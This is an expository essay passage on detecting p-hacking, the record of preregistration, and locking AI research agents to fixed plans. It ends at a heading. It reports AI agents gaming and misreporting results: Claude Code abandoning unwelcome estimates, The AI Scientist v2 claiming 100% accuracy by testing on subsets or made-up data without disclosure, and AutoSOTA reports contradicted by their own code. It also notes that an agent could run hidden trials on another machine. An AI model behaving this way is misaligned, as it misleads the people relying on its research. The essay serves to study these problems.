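Readers who have only published results can still look for signs of selection if they have results from many studies. The simplest test is to compare how many *p*-values fall just below and just above 0.05. Without selection, a field should produce about as many values of 0.049 as of 0.051. If 0.049 is much more common, some researchers have probably kept analysing until they reached significance, or published only when they did. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, found this bunching in manuscripts newly submitted to a journal. Peer review did little to change it, so much of the selection must have happened before review.

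With *p-curve*, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, an analyst takes only the significant results and checks how small their *p*-values are. The table shows the expected pattern in three situations.

| Source of the significant *p*-values | Share below 0.01 | Share between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, one planned test per study | 20% | 20% |
| Real effect, one planned test with 80% power | 74% | 3% |
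| No effect, smallest of 100 independent *p*-values | 64% | 1% |

If the significant *p*-values in a set of studies are spread evenly or cluster near 0.05, the studies give little evidence of a real effect. But a thorough search can defeat this test, as the bottom row shows. A researcher who stops at the first significant result often gets a value just under 0.05, while an agent that fits 100 models and reports the smallest *p*-value produces a pattern much like that of a real effect. Analyses of one dataset are correlated, so the pattern from an actual search would resemble a real effect less closely than the one shown here.

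Bunching of *p*-values just below 0.05 has a similar weakness, because it appears only when researchers search in small steps, as Simonsohn (2020) points out in *p-hacking fast and slow*. Dropping 57 of 25,000 observations will barely change a *p*-value of 0.09, so a researcher who continues in this way will probably stop just below 0.05. Switching to a different pair of experimental conditions can take the *p*-value from 0.72 to 0.001 at once. In his simulations, both kinds of search raised the false-positive rate from 5 to about 30 per cent, but only the small-step search caused bunching.

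Researchers also disagree about how accurate p-curve is when some studies have much more power than others. *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* recounts a simulation by two critics in which the true average power was 66 per cent and p-curve estimated it at 87 per cent. Simonsohn replied with simulations in which the error never exceeded 5 per cent.

Neither test is much use for judging a single report. If 1,000 researchers each test a real effect once, with 80 per cent power, about 27 of them will get a *p*-value between 0.04 and 0.05 without any p-hacking. AI agents create a new use for these tests, because one system can write hundreds of papers, which can be studied together as the work of a single analyst. The APE project (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) has agents write economics papers with no human guidance. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* describes how the economist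 Scott Cunningham collected all 651 of its papers and had an OpenAI model analyse them, mainly to find out how the agents present findings to human readers, but also whether they p-hack. Bunching in such a collection would be evidence against the system as a whole, but a lack of bunching would not clear it, since agents can easily search in large steps.

### Opening the logs

Cunningham found more direct evidence in the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *claude code 50 claude is holding* (2026), he describes giving agents the same minimum-wage study with slightly different hints about the expected effect. The logs show Claude Code running a model, looking at the estimate and stating that it will try another model because the estimate isn't what it expected. A log can therefore expose this behaviour, but he gives no counts, so the evidence doesn't show how common it is.

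*The More You Automate, the Less You See* measures how much such records help. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah collected research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and for each of four problems built a set of 200 projects, half of which had the problem. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of the problem and asked whether each project had it. In one condition they gave it only the finished paper, and in the other they added the logs and code.

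| Problem | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selecting results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

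Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. With the full record, the model caught 78 per cent of the problems. Its many false alarms would matter more in practice, where fewer than half of projects may have a given problem. If one project in ten has it, a flag will be correct only

0.1 × 0.783 / (0.1 × 0.783 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 22%

of the time. That is still better than the 10 per cent the reader started with, and enough to decide which projects a person should examine.

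The test was easier than real auditing in some ways. The prompt told the model which problem to look for. Some problems were rare in the real projects, so the researchers added them by hand. For example, they created leaks of test data by changing the code and then editing the logs to match, which guaranteed that the record contained evidence of the leak. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

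The same researchers found a problem that would have been hard to diagnose without the code. They gave the two systems data in which 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the true rule should have scored about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs. The code showed that it had often tested on a subset of the data or on data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

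### Do the files support the paper?

Several projects in 2026 check agents' papers against their code and results. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines reports by AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on existing machine-learning methods. The researchers' program, ReAgent, lists the claims in a report, finds the code that should support each one, and reruns the experiments. Of 188 projects, 92 could not be checked at all, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable.

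The researchers audited the other 96 by hand and found 28 whose code did not match the report. In ten, the code differed substantially from the method described. One report credited its improvement to a technique that the code never used. In seven, test data had leaked into training.

Rerunning the code would have missed some of these mismatches. Of the 33 projects that reproduced their reported numbers, eight had code that contradicted the report. ReAgent caught seven of those eight by reading the code. Across all the projects, it found 23 of the 28 mismatched ones and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. An adapted version of Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's method found all 28 but also flagged 66 of the 68 sound projects, so its flags were almost no help in telling the two groups apart. They designed the original method for different problems, so this is not a fair test of it.

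Programs that look for errors are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested language models on economics papers with known errors. The first reasoning models found about 30 per cent of the errors, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent when each paper contained one error. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI checker found errors in all 1,000 papers it examined from APE, and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Such checks also work on human research at scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied theirs to the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460, although a discrepancy does not necessarily affect an article's conclusion.

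A slanted report may contain no error for these programs to find. In the hypothetical comparison of training methods, the missing translation score might be in the same folder as the other scores, but nothing would lead a program that starts from the report's claims to open that file. To catch the omission, a checker has to start from the record, list every result in it, and identify the ones the report leaves out.

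An open record can also clear an honest agent of suspicion. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had the agents' code and raw model outputs, so they could rule out hidden experiments with some confidence, which they could not have done from two weak papers alone.

### Running the analyses that nobody reported

A complete log shows which analyses an agent ran, but an agent that ran only one may still have chosen an unusual one. To check for this, an analyst can do a *multiverse analysis*, which means listing the defensible options at each step, running all the combinations or a large sample of them, and showing the spread of results. For example, three outcomes, two samples, four sets of controls and two models give 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations. Plotting the 48 estimates from lowest to highest shows whether the reported one is typical.

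Reanalysing a study used to take weeks, but an AI agent can do it in an afternoon. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman describes having Claude Code reproduce one of her own studies and then run a multiverse analysis, which was much faster than doing the work herself. But Claude Code ended by reporting how often the results were significant. Hullman considers this a mistake because specifications are not random draws from anything. If 24 of 48 specifications support a hypothesis, an analyst can add 48 trivial variations on those 24 and report support in 72 of 96, or 75 per cent, without any change in the evidence.

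Miao and colleagues treated their 4,392 acceptable specifications on immigration as a multiverse, and 71 per cent gave negative estimates. The middle 95 per cent of estimates spanned 2.8 times the width of the average confidence interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents. A statistical model could predict the sign of an estimate quite accurately from the analysis choices alone. An agent that learns these patterns can therefore choose a specification likely to give a desired result.

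### How unusual is the reported result?

To turn the spread into a number, Miao and colleagues define the m-value. Let *t* be the reported result, and let *T* be the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random and run on the same data. Then

*m* = 2 × the smaller of Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) and Pr(*T* ≥ *t*).

The m-value measures how unusual a result is among those that other analyses of the same data would give, whereas a *p*-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on other data. The factor of two accounts for the fact that a result can be either unusually low or unusually high.

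Suppose that ten defensible ways of comparing training methods A and B put B ahead by these numbers of points:

−2.4, −1.6, −0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8, 2.6, 5.0

If an agent reports 1.1, seven of the ten results are that low or lower, and four are that high or higher. The smaller share is 0.4, so *m* is twice that, 0.8, and the report is unremarkable. If the agent reports 5.0, only one result in ten is that high, so *m* is 0.2, the smallest value above zero that ten specifications can give. Showing that a result is among the most extreme 5 per cent takes at least 40 specifications.

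Miao and colleagues get their specifications by a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents with each persona fit 100 models each, as in the persona experiments.
3. The system logs every model, including those the agent would not have reported.
4. An AI reviewer removes models with serious errors.
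5. The researchers calculate where the reported result falls among the rest.

On the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications before the review. This cost about $100, and anyone can reuse the set to judge other reports on the question.

They calculated m-values for 897 estimates from 42 of the human teams, and 13.5 per cent were below 0.05. Among statistically significant estimates, 40 per cent of the human teams' and 16.7 per cent of the agents' had m-values below 0.05.

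Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never used. If 5 per cent of the other estimates had fallen in the extremes, as expected, then 47.5 per cent of this fifth would have had to fall there to produce the overall figure. That is high, though not impossible for such models.

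### Who decides what is usual?

An m-value depends on which analyses the reviewer allows. The reviewer's instructions were to pass anything a competent researcher could defend, and the human experts who applied the same standard often disagreed. One human estimate had an extraordinarily strong Z-statistic of −12.2, yet its m-value was 0.03 because around 65 of the agents' approved specifications had Z-statistics at least as low. Immigration varied across only about 107 combinations of country and year, so statistics this large may come from models that treated each of the roughly 150,000 respondents as independent evidence. If so, a stricter reviewer would have removed those models, and the human estimate would have looked more extreme.

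The m-value is also least useful for detecting slant where analysts have the most freedom. In the immigration data, the middle 95 per cent of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. An agent could report a significant fall in support for welfare with a Z-statistic of −4, or a significant rise with one of 2.5. Neither would have an m-value below 0.05, so a reader who uses that threshold would accept both reports. The range is more informative, because it shows that these data can support either answer.

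The m-value also depends on how often the agents try an analysis, because it counts each specification they run. They were instructed to vary their methods widely, which probably widened the range of results and made extreme reports look more ordinary. Hullman's objection to counting specifications also applies here. Miao and colleagues partly answer it by defining the m-value relative to a stated way of sampling analyses. This makes the calculation meaningful, but doesn't show that the sample represents what good researchers would do.

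Sampling also adds uncertainty. If all 4,392 specifications were independent, an m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005. But each agent's later models build on its earlier ones. If each of the 60 agents contributed only one independent analysis, the standard error would be about 0.04, nearly as large as the m-value. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, and Miao and colleagues account for the dependence between models by resampling whole runs.

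A rare analysis can also be the best one. In the simulated hospital data that Allen and Peterson gave to language models, mergers raised prices in only three of the six departments. Suppose 98 agents average all six departments and estimate that prices had risen by about 4 per cent by the end of the period, while two examine the departments separately and report a rise of about 8 per cent in the affected ones. The 8 per cent estimate would have an m-value of about 0.04, although it describes the effect of the mergers better than the common estimate does. A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, and sometimes the choice will be justified.

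A bias is harder to detect when the sampling agents share it with the reporting agent. Suppose the defensible estimates of an effect are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of two points. A report of five points then has an m-value of about 0.01. If a bias raises all the sampling agents' estimates by three points, the same report has an m-value of 0.32, and the method clears it. An honest report of −1, which should have had an m-value of 0.62, gets one below 0.05, so the method flags it.

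Sampling agents with opposing beliefs protects against a bias somebody has thought of, such as one for or against immigration, but not against habits that all the agents share. Miao and colleagues' agents got nearly identical results in their first round whatever they believed, which suggests that they started from the same defaults. Different models can have different defaults. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet agents, for example, mostly used different statistics to measure market efficiency. An analysis that is normal for Opus could therefore look like an outlier to a checker that samples only from Sonnet.

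Miao and colleagues tested this by rebuilding their set with OpenAI's Codex. The human estimates ranked very similarly against the two sets (a correlation of 0.93), and for 93 per cent of the estimates the sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. That is reassuring, but the remaining 7 per cent is about 63 estimates, which is a lot compared with the 121 or so that the original set had flagged. Agreement between two models also cannot reveal a bias that both learned from the same published research. Researchers could look for such a bias by running the procedure on simulated data with a known effect and checking whether the agents' estimates centre on it.

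### What the logs leave out

A log records what an agent did and wrote, which may not include why it made a choice. In Cunningham's study, Claude Code stated its reason when it abandoned an unwelcome estimate. The pro-immigration agent that attributed a negative estimate to differences between countries gave a respectable reason for adding controls. But a reader needs to know whether it would have added them if the first estimate had been positive, and its log cannot show that.

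A checker can try to find out whether the negative estimate led an AI agent to add the controls. The checker can restart the agent from the same point in its log, replace the estimate with a positive one, and see whether the agent still adds them. Repeating this many times would show how much the result influences the choice. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah did something similar when they reversed the test scores of logged experiments and found that the systems changed their selections. No one can rerun a human analyst this way, and rerunning an agent requires the original model, which its company may have retired. The same researchers had to replace part of The AI Scientist v2 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

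Logs can also be incomplete. Cunningham doubts that requiring researchers to submit their session files would work, because it is easy to delete parts of the files. A researcher can also leave a file intact and submit only one of 50 sessions. A log kept by the company that runs the model would be harder to edit, but the researcher could still run analyses with another company's agent or on their own computer. If the data are public, nobody can count every analysis of them.

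The most difficult omission from the record is what the agent knew before it started. A language model's training text can include published studies of the dataset it is about to analyse. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah considered this so hard to avoid that they invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes for their experiments. The immigration surveys are much more exposed to this problem, because researchers have published both the data and hundreds of estimates from them. An agent that has learned which measure of immigration tends to give negative estimates can choose it on the first attempt, and its log will show only one analysis.

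## Does preregistration restrain human researchers?

In preregistration, researchers record and date their hypotheses and analysis plan before they can see the results, whereas a log is audited after the work is done. In Kasy and Spiess's model, preregistration protects readers from an analyst with its own aims, provided that the plan is specific and readers penalise any gap between plan and report. Human researchers and their journals often meet neither condition.

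### Three forms of commitment

The loosest form of preregistration is a registry entry. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database in which investigators state a trial's purpose, its design, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. Many major medical journals later made registration a condition of publication. An entry still leaves many choices open. If the outcome is listed as "pain", for example, investigators can choose the scale, the week of measurement, the patients to exclude and the statistical test.

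A *pre-analysis plan* is meant to settle those choices too. It states each hypothesis, how the researchers will clean the data, which observations they will drop and which model they will fit. Psychologists usually mean a plan like this when they call a study preregistered, but economists may not. The American Economic Association's registry requires only a few basic fields, and about half of the researchers who use it attach a plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* that nobody vets the plans or holds them to a minimum standard.

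The strictest form of preregistration is the Registered Report, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, describes the two stages. Reviewers first assess the question, methods and analysis plan, before the researchers collect any data. If the editor accepts the plan in principle, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods and add an appropriate discussion. The editor must approve any later changes, which can only be minor.

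| Form | What the researchers fix | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Design and main outcomes | Usually nobody, unless a reader compares it with the paper |
| Pre-analysis plan | Hypotheses, exclusions, models and tests | Usually nobody, unless a reader compares it with the paper |
| Registered Report | The same, and the journal fixes its decision to publish | Reviewers and an editor, before the data exist and again afterwards |

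Only Registered Reports remove the reward for a significant result. A researcher with an ordinary preregistration knows that a journal may still reject a null finding, and so has a reason to depart from the plan or leave the study unpublished.

### Do preregistered studies find fewer effects?

If researchers have been searching for significant results, preregistration should make such results rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones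 had.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have claimed success, depending on whether the twelve included the two trials that did succeed on their primary outcome. That would be about the same rate as before 2000.

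The dates weaken this explanation. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had a registry entry before publication. Twelve of the 25 later trials first received funding in 1996 or earlier, before the law that created the registry, so their investigators could have registered before seeing the results but not before planning the trial. Ten of the 25 also came from just four projects, so they are not 25 separate tests. Meanwhile, the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the trials, and ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some rival explanations, such as a move away from placebos (60 per cent of trials used one before 2000 and 64 per cent after), but they say their design cannot establish a cause.

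The contrast is also large in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap could arise because researchers use Registered Reports to repeat doubtful earlier studies, but according to the preprint, excluding direct replications raised the Registered Reports' share only to 50 per cent.

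A short calculation shows that 96 per cent is too high to be a fair record of the tests that psychologists ran. Let *t* be the share of hypotheses that are true. If every study appears and nobody searches, the share with positive results should be

*t* × power + (1 − *t*) × α.

If studies have 80 per cent power, even psychologists whose hypotheses were always true would get positive results only 80 per cent of the time. At that power, and with α at 0.05, the Registered Reports' rate of 44 per cent is what we would expect if about half the hypotheses were true (*t* = 0.52). We can't tell from the comparison with standard reports how much of their excess of positive results comes from p-hacking and how much from unpublished null results, because Registered Reports guard against both.

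Ordinary preregistration, without review of the plan, has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they were no less likely to report significant results, and their effects were not clearly smaller. They conclude in the abstract that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking". About 68 per cent of results were positive in both groups, but the uncertainty is considerable. Given the 99 per cent interval for the difference, the true figure for preregistered studies could be anywhere from about 55 to 79 per cent.

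Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, offers an unusual test of preregistration. If those powers do not exist, every significant result is a false positive or the product of a flawed experiment, and honest tests should produce significant results about 5 per cent of the time. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry at Edinburgh University whose administrators review each confirmatory plan and request changes to almost every one. Nobody can alter or withdraw a plan once testing starts. The preregistered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (47 per cent) in other studies from the same journals. An earlier analysis, *Registered reports*, covers a parapsychology journal that accepted papers before their results existed. In those papers, 8.4 per cent of tests were significant, compared with 28.4 per cent in ordinary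 papers.

| Studies compared | Positive results with preregistration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials, registry entry | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology, plan that nobody reviewed | about 68% | about 68% |
| Parapsychology, plan reviewed by a registry | 16% | 47% |
| Psychology, Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology, early Registered Reports | 8% | 28% |

Wiseman and Watt suggest that preregistration works when somebody scrutinises the plan, which fits every row except the first. The registry did not scrutinise the heart trials' plans, but the trials were expensive and their funder supervised them closely. The parapsychology results also need some caution, because Watt helped to found the registry she was assessing, and 15 of its 53 confirmatory studies had posted no results that she and Wiseman could count.

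### A detailed plan seems to matter in economics

Brodeur and colleagues tested registration and pre-analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 described trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of the 83 had a pre-analysis plan.

Their main method, a *caliper test*, looks for bunching just past the significance threshold. For the 5 per cent threshold, they used Z-statistics within 0.5 of 1.96. Results in this band were two percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial was registered, a difference well within what chance would produce. Among registered trials, results in the band were about ten points less likely to be significant if the trial also had a plan.

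They also estimated how strongly journals favour significant results. In registered trials without a plan, a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. With a plan, it was 1.38 times as likely.

Several details make this evidence less convincing. The plans made no difference at the 10 per cent threshold. Trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than trials that had never registered. If plans restrain researchers, trials with a plan should do better than both groups. Economists who register without a plan may differ from the rest in some way that the data do not capture. The caliper test, like other tests for bunching, also misses searches that move in large steps. Brodeur and colleagues had not included the analysis of plans in their own plan, and they label it exploratory.

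Many registry entries were too vague to constrain the researchers. Some listed outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices", which an economist could measure in dozens of ways. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles used outcomes that were not in the entry, and eight of the 83 articles reported none of their registered outcomes among their main results.

None of these comparisons was randomised. Researchers chose to preregister, or a journal or funder required it, and the preregistered studies differed from the others in other ways too. Authors may choose a Registered Report for a risky idea because publication is guaranteed. Sceptics of psychic powers may be keener than believers to register. In economics, trials in the five most prestigious journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered than trials elsewhere. A better test would be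 to require randomly chosen research teams to preregister and compare their results with those of the other teams.

### Departing from the plan

A plan can restrain researchers only if they follow it or admit that they have not. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the original protocol, or in the registry entry if they could not get the protocol. They accepted any change that the authors had disclosed.

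Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. Goldacre's team did not measure whether the changes made the treatments look better, and a missing secondary outcome often matters little. But they cite a review of earlier research in which, among the studies that examined the question, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

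The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs, at least online, but the *Annals* editors objected that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". All five journals were listed as endorsing a reporting standard that allows changes but requires authors to declare them.

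Both *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their papers included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. This comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial, and even the editors made a mistake with a hepatitis C trial. One of its planned outcomes was whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The editors said the paper had reported this, but the figure they cited was for the fourth week during treatment.

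Psychologists have done no better. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined papers that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or because it lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans. The authors fully disclosed every deviation in one study, but not in the remaining 24.

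Some of these deviations were minor. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and disclosed it. But 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the analysis. Researchers can use such changes to turn a null result into a significant one. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues assessed a later and larger set of plans, and also found that papers departed from them mostly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions.

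Researchers also change their hypotheses after preregistering them. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. In 52 per cent of the studies, the article left out at least one planned hypothesis, and in 57 per cent it added at least one. In 18 per cent, a hypothesis changed direction, for example from predicting an increase to predicting a decrease. The team expected the added and altered hypotheses to be significant more often than the others but did not find good evidence of this. Carelessness, or a reviewer's request for a simpler story, could explain many of the changes.

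In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them. They succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts, compared with about half in earlier replication projects, which they credited to careful methods, including large samples and preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments, but the paper wrongly stated that they had also preregistered the overall analysis behind its main claim. The journal raised further concerns in its retraction notice, including that the researchers had chosen measures and analyses when they already knew the data. The researchers accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other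 concerns.

The high replication rate may still be real, since the retraction was not based on faults in the individual experiments. But the authors included prominent advocates of preregistration, and neither they nor the journal's reviewers caught the false statement before publication. Critics found it by comparing the paper with the project's records, which they could do only because the team had made those records public.

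### Can researchers slant a study before it starts?

Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that published findings would still conflict even if every researcher wrote a complete plan and followed it. Journals would still reward novelty, so researchers would gain from getting results that differ from earlier ones. Results would also still be fragile, meaning that reasonable changes to an experiment or analysis can alter them. A researcher who knows the field can therefore guess which design will give a publishable result and preregister that one, which Maziarz calls *pre-hacking*.

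His examples include a company that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit from its drug. Suppose a drug improves symptoms by six points in a third of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average gain will be two points in a trial of all patients and six in a trial of the responsive third. Both estimates are correct, and the second is misleading only if the company reports that the drug works without saying for whom, which is a fault in the conclusion rather than the plan.

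A poor choice of placebo is harder to excuse. Some older allergy drugs cause a dry mouth, so if the comparison group takes a sugar pill, patients can guess whether they have the real drug, and their expectations may make it look more effective. A pill that dries the mouth without treating the allergy would be a fairer comparison. A company that preregisters the sugar pill has disclosed its choice, but the estimate will be just as biased.

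Maziarz's argument has limits. If a treatment has no effect under any of the available designs, and each design is unbiased, choosing one in advance does not raise the chance of a false positive above 5 per cent. If 20 teams each preregister a test of that treatment, about one will find an effect by chance, and readers can look up the other 19 tests in the registry. That is much better than one team running 20 tests and hiding 19. The argument is stronger when the data already exist, because a researcher who has seen them, or has read other people's analyses of them, can preregister a specification whose result they already know.

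Defenders of preregistration can also reply that its purpose is more modest. According to Maziarz, the psychologist Daniël Lakens holds that a plan lets other people judge how severely a study tested its prediction, meaning how likely the test was to show that the prediction was false if it was. On this view, researchers may depart from the plan, and sometimes should. If the data violate an assumption of the planned test, a different test will give a more valid answer. The plan makes the change visible, so readers can judge whether it was justified.

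Mark Rubin, another critic whom Maziarz cites, objects that a plan helps readers judge a test's severity only if the researcher may not deviate from it. He also argues that readers need not know which decisions came before the data if researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways. Rubin's first point seems too strict. If a researcher switches tests, gives the reason and reports both results, readers know more than they would have without a plan.

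Lakens's defence depends on somebody comparing the paper with its plan. In the study by Claesen and colleagues, a reader who relied on the preregistration badge would have missed deviations in 24 of 27 cases. Even people who write about preregistration can misreport the evidence. Maziarz weakens his own argument by reporting that only 7 per cent of those studies deviated from their plans, when 7 per cent is the share that did not.

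### The conclusion is still open

A researcher can follow a plan exactly and still describe the result misleadingly. Leading medical journals had long required registration by the time of the heart trials that Khan and colleagues examined, yet more than half of the abstracts contained spin. Fixing the primary outcome in advance may even encourage spin, because investigators who can no longer replace a disappointing outcome with a better one can still open the discussion with the better one. Nearly half of the registered trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed had a significant secondary result that could be used this way.

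Registration makes this kind of spin easier to catch because it puts the primary outcome on record. It does not help a reader check the conclusion unless the researchers also stated in advance a rule for drawing conclusions from the results. Kaplan and Irvin's list of compulsory items for ClinicalTrials.gov does not include such a rule. The teams in the immigration experiment all submitted plans, but without a common rule, they still reached different conclusions from similar estimates.

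## Can a plan fixed in advance bind an AI agent?

Human researchers often depart from their plans without anyone noticing, because comparing a plan with a paper takes a reader hours. Software can compare two files in an instant. The person running an AI agent can also control which data it reads and which programs it starts, and no registry has that much control over a human researcher.

### What software can enforce

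A user can withhold the data from an agent until it has fixed its plan. With a survey, for example, the agent gets a list of the variables and a description of how the survey was done, writes its plan, and only then receives the responses. Human researchers often already have the data when they write a plan, and readers must take their word that they have not looked at it. The software running the agent can also log every analysis, so readers can count them, at least for that session.

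A *cryptographic hash* shows whether the plan has changed. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and altering a single comma produces a different string. If the user publishes the hash on a dated public page, anyone can later recompute it from the plan and check that the two hashes match.

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) used hashes to hold themselves to their plan. They tested how well language models could run simulated greenhouses for a year at 48 sites, compared with a conventional optimisation program. The experiment would not start unless the hashes of all 167 locked files matched.

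Partway through, they found a bug that fed some inputs to the optimiser in the wrong order. They fixed it under a new lock, reran the affected work and published both sets of results. The optimiser's lead over one model, GLM-5.3 Flash, grew from 1.43 euros per square metre (*p* = 0.29) to 3.99 (*p* < 0.001).

A lock that allowed no changes would have kept a faulty comparison in place. But when changes are allowed, an analyst who wants a larger gap can hunt for bugs until the result improves, then stop. Readers can't tell from the locks alone whether a fix was honest, but the locks preserve evidence that can help them judge. In this case, the evidence suggests an honest repair, because the bug had also roughly doubled one prediction tool's error on separate development data.

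### What happens before the lock, or outside it

A hash shows that a plan has not changed since a certain date, but not what its author already knew. If the data are public, a user can have an agent run 20 analyses, write a plan for the most favourable one, hash the plan and run that analysis again under full supervision. The official log will show one planned test. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 analyses gives a false positive that the user can register.

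People could always rehearse in this way, but it used to take weeks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* quotes economists who doubted that preregistration has any benefit when "it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". The paper argues that low costs make a plan more necessary, since expense no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions of an experiment. Low costs also make a plan easier to get around, so both sides have a point. The paper proposes a template for disclosing how many prompts and models researchers tried beforehand. This helps readers judge the work of honest researchers, though the paper acknowledges that others could lie.

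A lock also binds only the copy of the agent that runs inside it. The user can try plans with another copy elsewhere and bring back only the one that worked. An agent with access to a second computer could do the same without telling its user.

Withholding the data is less useful if the model learned in training which specifications tend to give which results. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe Brain Researcher, a brain-imaging system. Several of their datasets are public, and they say they cannot rule out that the models had memorised published findings from them. Data collected after the model's training avoid this problem.

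*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public, machine-readable repository in which AI systems would register every hypothesis before testing it in a simulation or automated laboratory. The experiment's software could submit each entry automatically, so omitting one would have to be deliberate. Readers would then know how many hypotheses the agents had tried.

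The repository would not stop anyone from running tests elsewhere first, and Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to agree and comply would be hard. Their own experiment shows another difficulty. They asked 12 models to suggest hypotheses that would extend published papers. For materials science, taking ten suggestions from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Honest agents would therefore fill the repository with near-copies, making it harder to spot a user who registers one idea in many slightly different forms and reports the form that succeeds.

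### How CONFIRM locks a claim

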